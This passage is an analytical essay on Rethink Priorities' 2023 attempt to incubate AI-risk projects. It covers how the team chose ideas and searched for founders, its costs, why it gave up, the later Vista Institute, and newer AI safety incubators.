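The team also planned fewer projects. In late March, Buhl (2023) asked forum readers for ideas in *What longtermist projects would you like to see implemented?* and wrote that the team aimed to incubate two or three projects that year, either as internal pilots or with outside founders. By May the target was one, partly because Snodin's target ran only to the end of October while Buhl's covered the whole year. But when the team applied for money to hire its founder in residence, it was still aiming for one project and had moved the deadline to the end of November. In December, Snodin expected the launch in early January.

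## The 2023 attempt to incubate AI projects and its lessons

When Snodin posted his reflections on 19 December 2023, the Existential Security team had spent eight months on incubation and was about to launch one project. It had already decided to stop seeking outside founders by default. Snodin reports that the team initially listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, took four to a founder search, and ended with one founding team.

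### The list of 20

Other people suggested about 80% of the 300 ideas. Three researchers scored them in a table like the one from 2022, spending about two minutes on each, and then asked one or two trusted people in each field to comment on the best ideas. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and another checked the reasoning. All this took about 100 hours.

That summer Rethink Priorities published 20 of the ideas as *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk*, which Buhl wrote with help from Kraprayoon. The team left out some of the ideas it liked best because they were confidential, sensitive or especially risky. Eleven of the 20 concern AI, five concern biological risks, and three concern research and grantmaking within effective altruism. The last, a crisis planning and response unit, could deal with AI or pandemics. The team's five tentative favourites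 were better information security at AI labs, coordination between labs, bringing people into AI policy, helping researchers move from AI capabilities to AI safety, and finding markets for technologies that protect against pandemics.

Buhl was frank about how rough the ranking was. She told a reader that the score for impact assumed very successful execution, at about the 90th percentile, and was "basically just a guess". When another reader asked for the scores, she declined, because people could easily give too much weight to a ranked list from a respected research organisation. The team guessed that it would drop any given idea with a probability of about 40% after another 5 to 10 hours of work, which was roughly its rate in late 2022. On that guess, 8 of the 20 would go. In the end the team took only 4 of the 19 ideas it seriously considered to a founder search, so nearly 80% fell away.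 (The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The 19 may have included unpublished ideas, and reaching a search was a harder test than surviving ten hours of research.)

One reader with experience of British policy liked the idea of bringing people into AI policy but found the description unconvincing. The reader saw little point in getting people into government jobs without giving them direction and something to do there, since success in policy also depends on think tanks, advocates and lobbyists. Buhl agreed that policy needs people in many kinds of role, but thought a single project could sensibly concentrate on one or two. She added that the project would also give recruits the knowledge, skills and opportunities to have a good effect in government. This is a fair answer, although it makes the project's value depend on other organisations working out what the recruits should push for.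 The exchange matters more in hindsight because the team went on to launch this idea.

### Two and a half years of work for one launch

Between 1 April and 1 December, Rethink Priorities put about 2.5 FTE-years into incubation. The team's four full-time members did most of the work, and about one full-time person from Special Projects helped from August. The team spent another 0.4 FTE-years on an AI advocacy project that came out of its research and that it had run itself since June. Snodin doesn't name the project, and he writes that it had a positive effect on AI advocacy without giving details that would let a reader check.

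The project with outside founders would help university students worried about extreme AI risks prepare for careers in US policy. Rethink Priorities advertised for a founder or founding team, with a deadline of 25 September, and suggested starting with a cheap pilot such as a campus policy competition. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, Rethink Priorities chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had never worked together. Joseph had founded a university nonprofit that raised $300,000 for charity over three years. Saxena was a lawyer with a doctorate who had run legal work and partnerships at a software start-up.

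Rethink Priorities provided about $65,000 to start the project. Araujo added a $25,000 grant through Manifund for the pilot's costs, partly because other grantmakers could not decide before the founders were due to start in January. He disclosed that the idea came from his former team and that he would help oversee the project.

The launch was about two months behind the May plan, and the team had dropped or fallen behind on its other targets. Snodin thought those targets had been quite ambitious, and he took the slow progress as only small-to-moderate evidence against the team's ability to do this kind of work. That seems reasonable for the delay, but the amount of work involved is more worrying, because the launch took about 30 person-months, while the May plan had implied about 17.

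From these results Snodin estimated, very roughly, that five full-time people with similar skills would launch two projects a year. The estimate scales up the team's own record of one launch in 2.5 FTE-years, and it counts a launch that had not happened yet. If launches came at random but at a steady average rate, that record would be consistent (at 95% confidence) with a team of five launching anything from one project every 20 years to 11 projects a year. The next launch might have taken less work, since the team already had other ideas that it thought deserved a search. It might also have been harder, if the team had begun with the idea that was easiest to staff.

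Snodin gives no cost per launch. As a rough illustration, 2.5 FTE-years at the team's average 2022 cost comes to about $400,000, and the starting money brings the total to about $460,000. On these figures, Rethink Priorities spent about six times as much on choosing ideas and finding founders as it set aside for the project itself.

### Why the team gave up incubation

Snodin found it harder to raise money than he had expected, even after allowing for the effects of the FTX collapse. Funders had a higher bar for new projects, and large funders took longer to answer applications. Others on the team had been surprised too. When a reader asked why the list of 20 ideas included nothing on raising money for AI safety, a team member replied that when they gathered the ideas, it had not been clear that the field was short of money rather than talent.

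When money is tight, a new organisation is worth less to the field, because it competes with existing ones for the same grants. The funding shortage also kept the team from offering founders a secure income or hiring people who had run an incubator before. It threatened the team's own budget too, though Snodin admits the team had not tried every funding source before it changed course.

The funders he spoke to also doubted incubation itself. They weren't sure the field needed more projects rather than better ones, and they suspected that founders might do better with their own ideas. They thought the hardest part might be finding very strong founders, and saw no clear reason why this team would be especially good at it. Snodin adds that none of them claimed to have thought very deeply about the value of incubation. But their doubt about the team was hard to rebut, because its members were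 generalists with one to five years of experience in existential risk work, and the organisations they had helped to found were small and recent.

Working only on AI made the job harder, although Snodin still thought it was the right choice. Many AI projects sell no product and get little quick feedback, so ordinary business experience is less useful. Their founders need to know the field and the people in it. They also need to care strongly about reducing extreme risks, because these projects can easily do more harm than good. Experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, whom the team had been interested in recruiting, were therefore a poor fit. The team also knew less about AI risk, relative to others in the field, than about subjects such as civilisational resilience.

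Many of the AI ideas, such as new research agendas, called for persuading an existing group to take them up rather than founding a new organisation. Coordination between AI labs, one of the five favourites on the list, had a similar problem. A reader pointed out that the labs' own governance teams were better placed to do it and that the new Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, seemed to have the same aim. A team member mostly agreed, but still saw room for work with groups outside the major labs, such as open-source developers. One commenter on Snodin's reflections had come to the same view about AI incubation in general, because a large think tank already has the staff, money and reputation that a small new team would have to assemble.

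This argument is better than the one about funding, because it would still hold if donors became generous again. It also fits the team's plan to look next at running important projects in-house.

Snodin was least sure about the supply of founders. The team had run only one full search, for the policy-careers project, and found few candidates with the skills it most wanted, such as a good knowledge of careers in US policy. Sources such as 80,000 Hours also had fewer strong leads than he expected. But one search is weak evidence, and its terms probably put people off, especially those with good jobs in Washington. Rethink Priorities offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work, promised support only through the pilot, and expected the founders to raise their own money after that. The middle of that range, $66,000 a year, was less than the $69,000 salary Rethink Priorities listed for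 its research fellows, who were temporary junior staff, in a funding request from the same year. The apparent shortage of founders was therefore partly another effect of the shortage of money. Snodin partly acknowledges this when he says that the lack of financial security may have deterred the most experienced people.

A commenter asked Snodin how quickly the good ideas would run out. His impression was that many great projects were possible, given a well-suited founding team and support for it, but he added that "well-suited" might be quite a high bar.

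### Second thoughts about the method

Snodin also came to doubt the weighted factor model. When a commenter asked why, he recalled that its results had differed little from the team's first intuitions and that the researchers had known little about each project when they filled it in. He now thought it would have been better to learn in detail what the central people in AI risk believed, and that their knowledge more than made up for the danger of bias and groupthink. Another option was to study one area thoroughly, such as US AI policy, before looking for project ideas in it.

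The model cannot have taken much time. The whole process behind the list of 20 took about 100 hours, compared with about 5,000 hours in 2.5 FTE-years. The team later spent many more hours on projects that it then judged not worth incubating. At least once, it found that an area was crowded after a fairly thorough check had suggested a gap. People already working in the area could probably have told the team this in a short conversation, which supports Snodin's preference for asking them first.

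The team did produce some research that others could use. It wrote a proposal for a group that would plan for AI crises. Rethink Priorities later published another proposal from its incubation work, for a group that would analyse scenarios for AI safety strategy.

Snodin lists several approaches that the team never tried. It could have trained a cohort of possible founders and let them test working together, as the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship does. It could also have reached out to traditional entrepreneurs, put much more effort into courting a few very promising people, designed projects around particular founders, or employed a founder in residence. Most of these approaches start with the founder rather than with a list of project ideas, as the team had done. Several promising, well-connected founders had asked the team for help unprompted, but it had little to offer them. Snodin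 usually advised people thinking of starting an incubator to found something else first, since a track record makes it easier to advise founders, attract them and raise money.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Much of this was already known in 2021, when Leung, Clifford and Kagan published a retrospective on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. They had run the project from April 2020 to May 2021 with funding from Open Philanthropy, and spent about $300,000 and two FTE-years testing ways to help people start longtermist organisations.

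Their main trial was a part-time fellowship in which ten people explored ideas for ten weeks with regular coaching. Seven individuals or pairs finished, five applied for funding and three received offers. Only one accepted, a researcher who got $53,000 for six months to study practical measures such as improving air quality and preparing for nuclear war. In a second trial, the organisers picked 15 ideas, found a respected adviser for each and looked for founders. Only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. The others stalled because the advisers lost enthusiasm, the ideas needed more work, or the organisers could not promise enough support.

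The second trial offers some evidence about the funders' suspicion that people should find their own ideas. Of the 50 possible founders the organisers approached, 24% applied to lead a project somebody else had thought of. This suggests that an incubator can interest people in its ideas, though it doesn't show that they would succeed.

The project also had better evidence than Snodin's on the supply of founders. More than 250 people answered its survey, and fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism. A reader posting as An1lam objected that this standard was too strict, because the founders of several successful organisations in the movement had not founded one before. Leung replied that she and her colleagues had meant only that few people were ready to start a substantial organisation straight away, which was why they favoured programmes that would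 make up for a lack of experience.

The three organisers advised against another general longtermist incubator, and against an AI incubator whose staff lacked experience in AI. Rethink Priorities' team went on to run a general incubator and then an AI one, despite its weaker knowledge of AI risk. The team's output was also similar to that of the earlier project, which produced one funded researcher from two FTE-years of work, while Snodin's team produced one founding team from 2.5. This gives his productivity estimate a little more support, if a six-month research grant counts as a launch.

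### What became of the project and the team

The policy-careers project appears to have become the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which Saxena co-directs and Rethink Priorities fiscally sponsors. Open Philanthropy's *The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building* records a grant of $846,265, about 13 times Rethink Priorities' initial funding. The institute's focus has shifted from policy careers in general towards law. It pays students and recent graduates to do research, often with law professors. A notice on the grants site Granted AI lists two fellows for autumn 2024 and seven for autumn 2025. About two years after its founding, the institute was looking for a head of operations at $95,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Torre's *Head of Operations at Vista Institute for AI Policy*.

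The team's one launch survived and grew, which makes its work in 2023 look better than it did that December. Grants and fellowships don't show how many people the institute has helped into policy jobs. The move towards law suits Saxena's training. It also fits the funders' view that founders should work out their own ideas, although these founders began with someone else's.

The team broke up quickly. Araujo and Kraprayoon had joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy before the new founders started work. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute's mission as reducing risks from the most advanced AI systems, through research and by strengthening coordination and talent in AI governance. Snodin was stepping back from his role too, though he said this was not why the team gave up incubation. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities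 General Support 2024* (2024), a grant of $2.1 million, still lists existential security among the programmes. Rethink Priorities later stopped listing staff under that heading. For 2026 it planned a new AI strategy team, whose priorities would again include incubating initiatives.

### Later incubators and the funding forecast

Snodin expected funding for projects on AI risk to improve significantly in one to two years, which would mean by about the end of 2025. He thought it could be a very good time to start new organisations, and at least two groups have tried to do so.

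Catalyze Impact ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 for 11 young AI safety organisations, some commercial and some not. Some got initial funding through its donor network. Longterm Wiki reports that the pilot drew more than 200 applicants, so many people were willing to try, whatever their quality. Seldon Labs invests in start-ups that work on AI security and related tools. The teams in its first batch raised more than $10 million in total, and it planned to take another five to ten teams in San Francisco from January to April 2026.

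The newer programmes suggest that some of Snodin's objections to AI incubation apply mainly to policy and advocacy, and much less to technical start-ups. They don't show that his team gave up too early, because Seldon works with existing teams and backs companies with products to sell, which can raise money from investors as well as charitable donors. The Existential Security team was mostly considering projects without a product, and it had to find the founders.

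Vista and Seldon's companies succeeded in raising money, as one would expect if Snodin was right about funding. But one could have found a few such projects in a bad year too, so they can't show whether funding improved across the field.

In mid-2026 Rethink Priorities began looking for founders again, this time in animal welfare. It invited people to get in touch by 19 July if they might start an organisation for neglected animals such as insects, shrimp and wild animals, or one concerned with how AI and other technology will affect animals. Applicants did not need to have an idea already. Rethink Priorities offered three to six months of funding, enough for founders to leave their jobs, and was willing to employ some as entrepreneurs in residence. The Existential Security team had wanted to offer founders this kind of security but could not afford to. Few organisations work on these animals,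 so a good idea is also less likely to belong inside an existing one. The motive resembles the 2021 case for megaprojects. Rethink Priorities expected animal advocacy to receive much more money soon and wanted organisations to be ready to use it.
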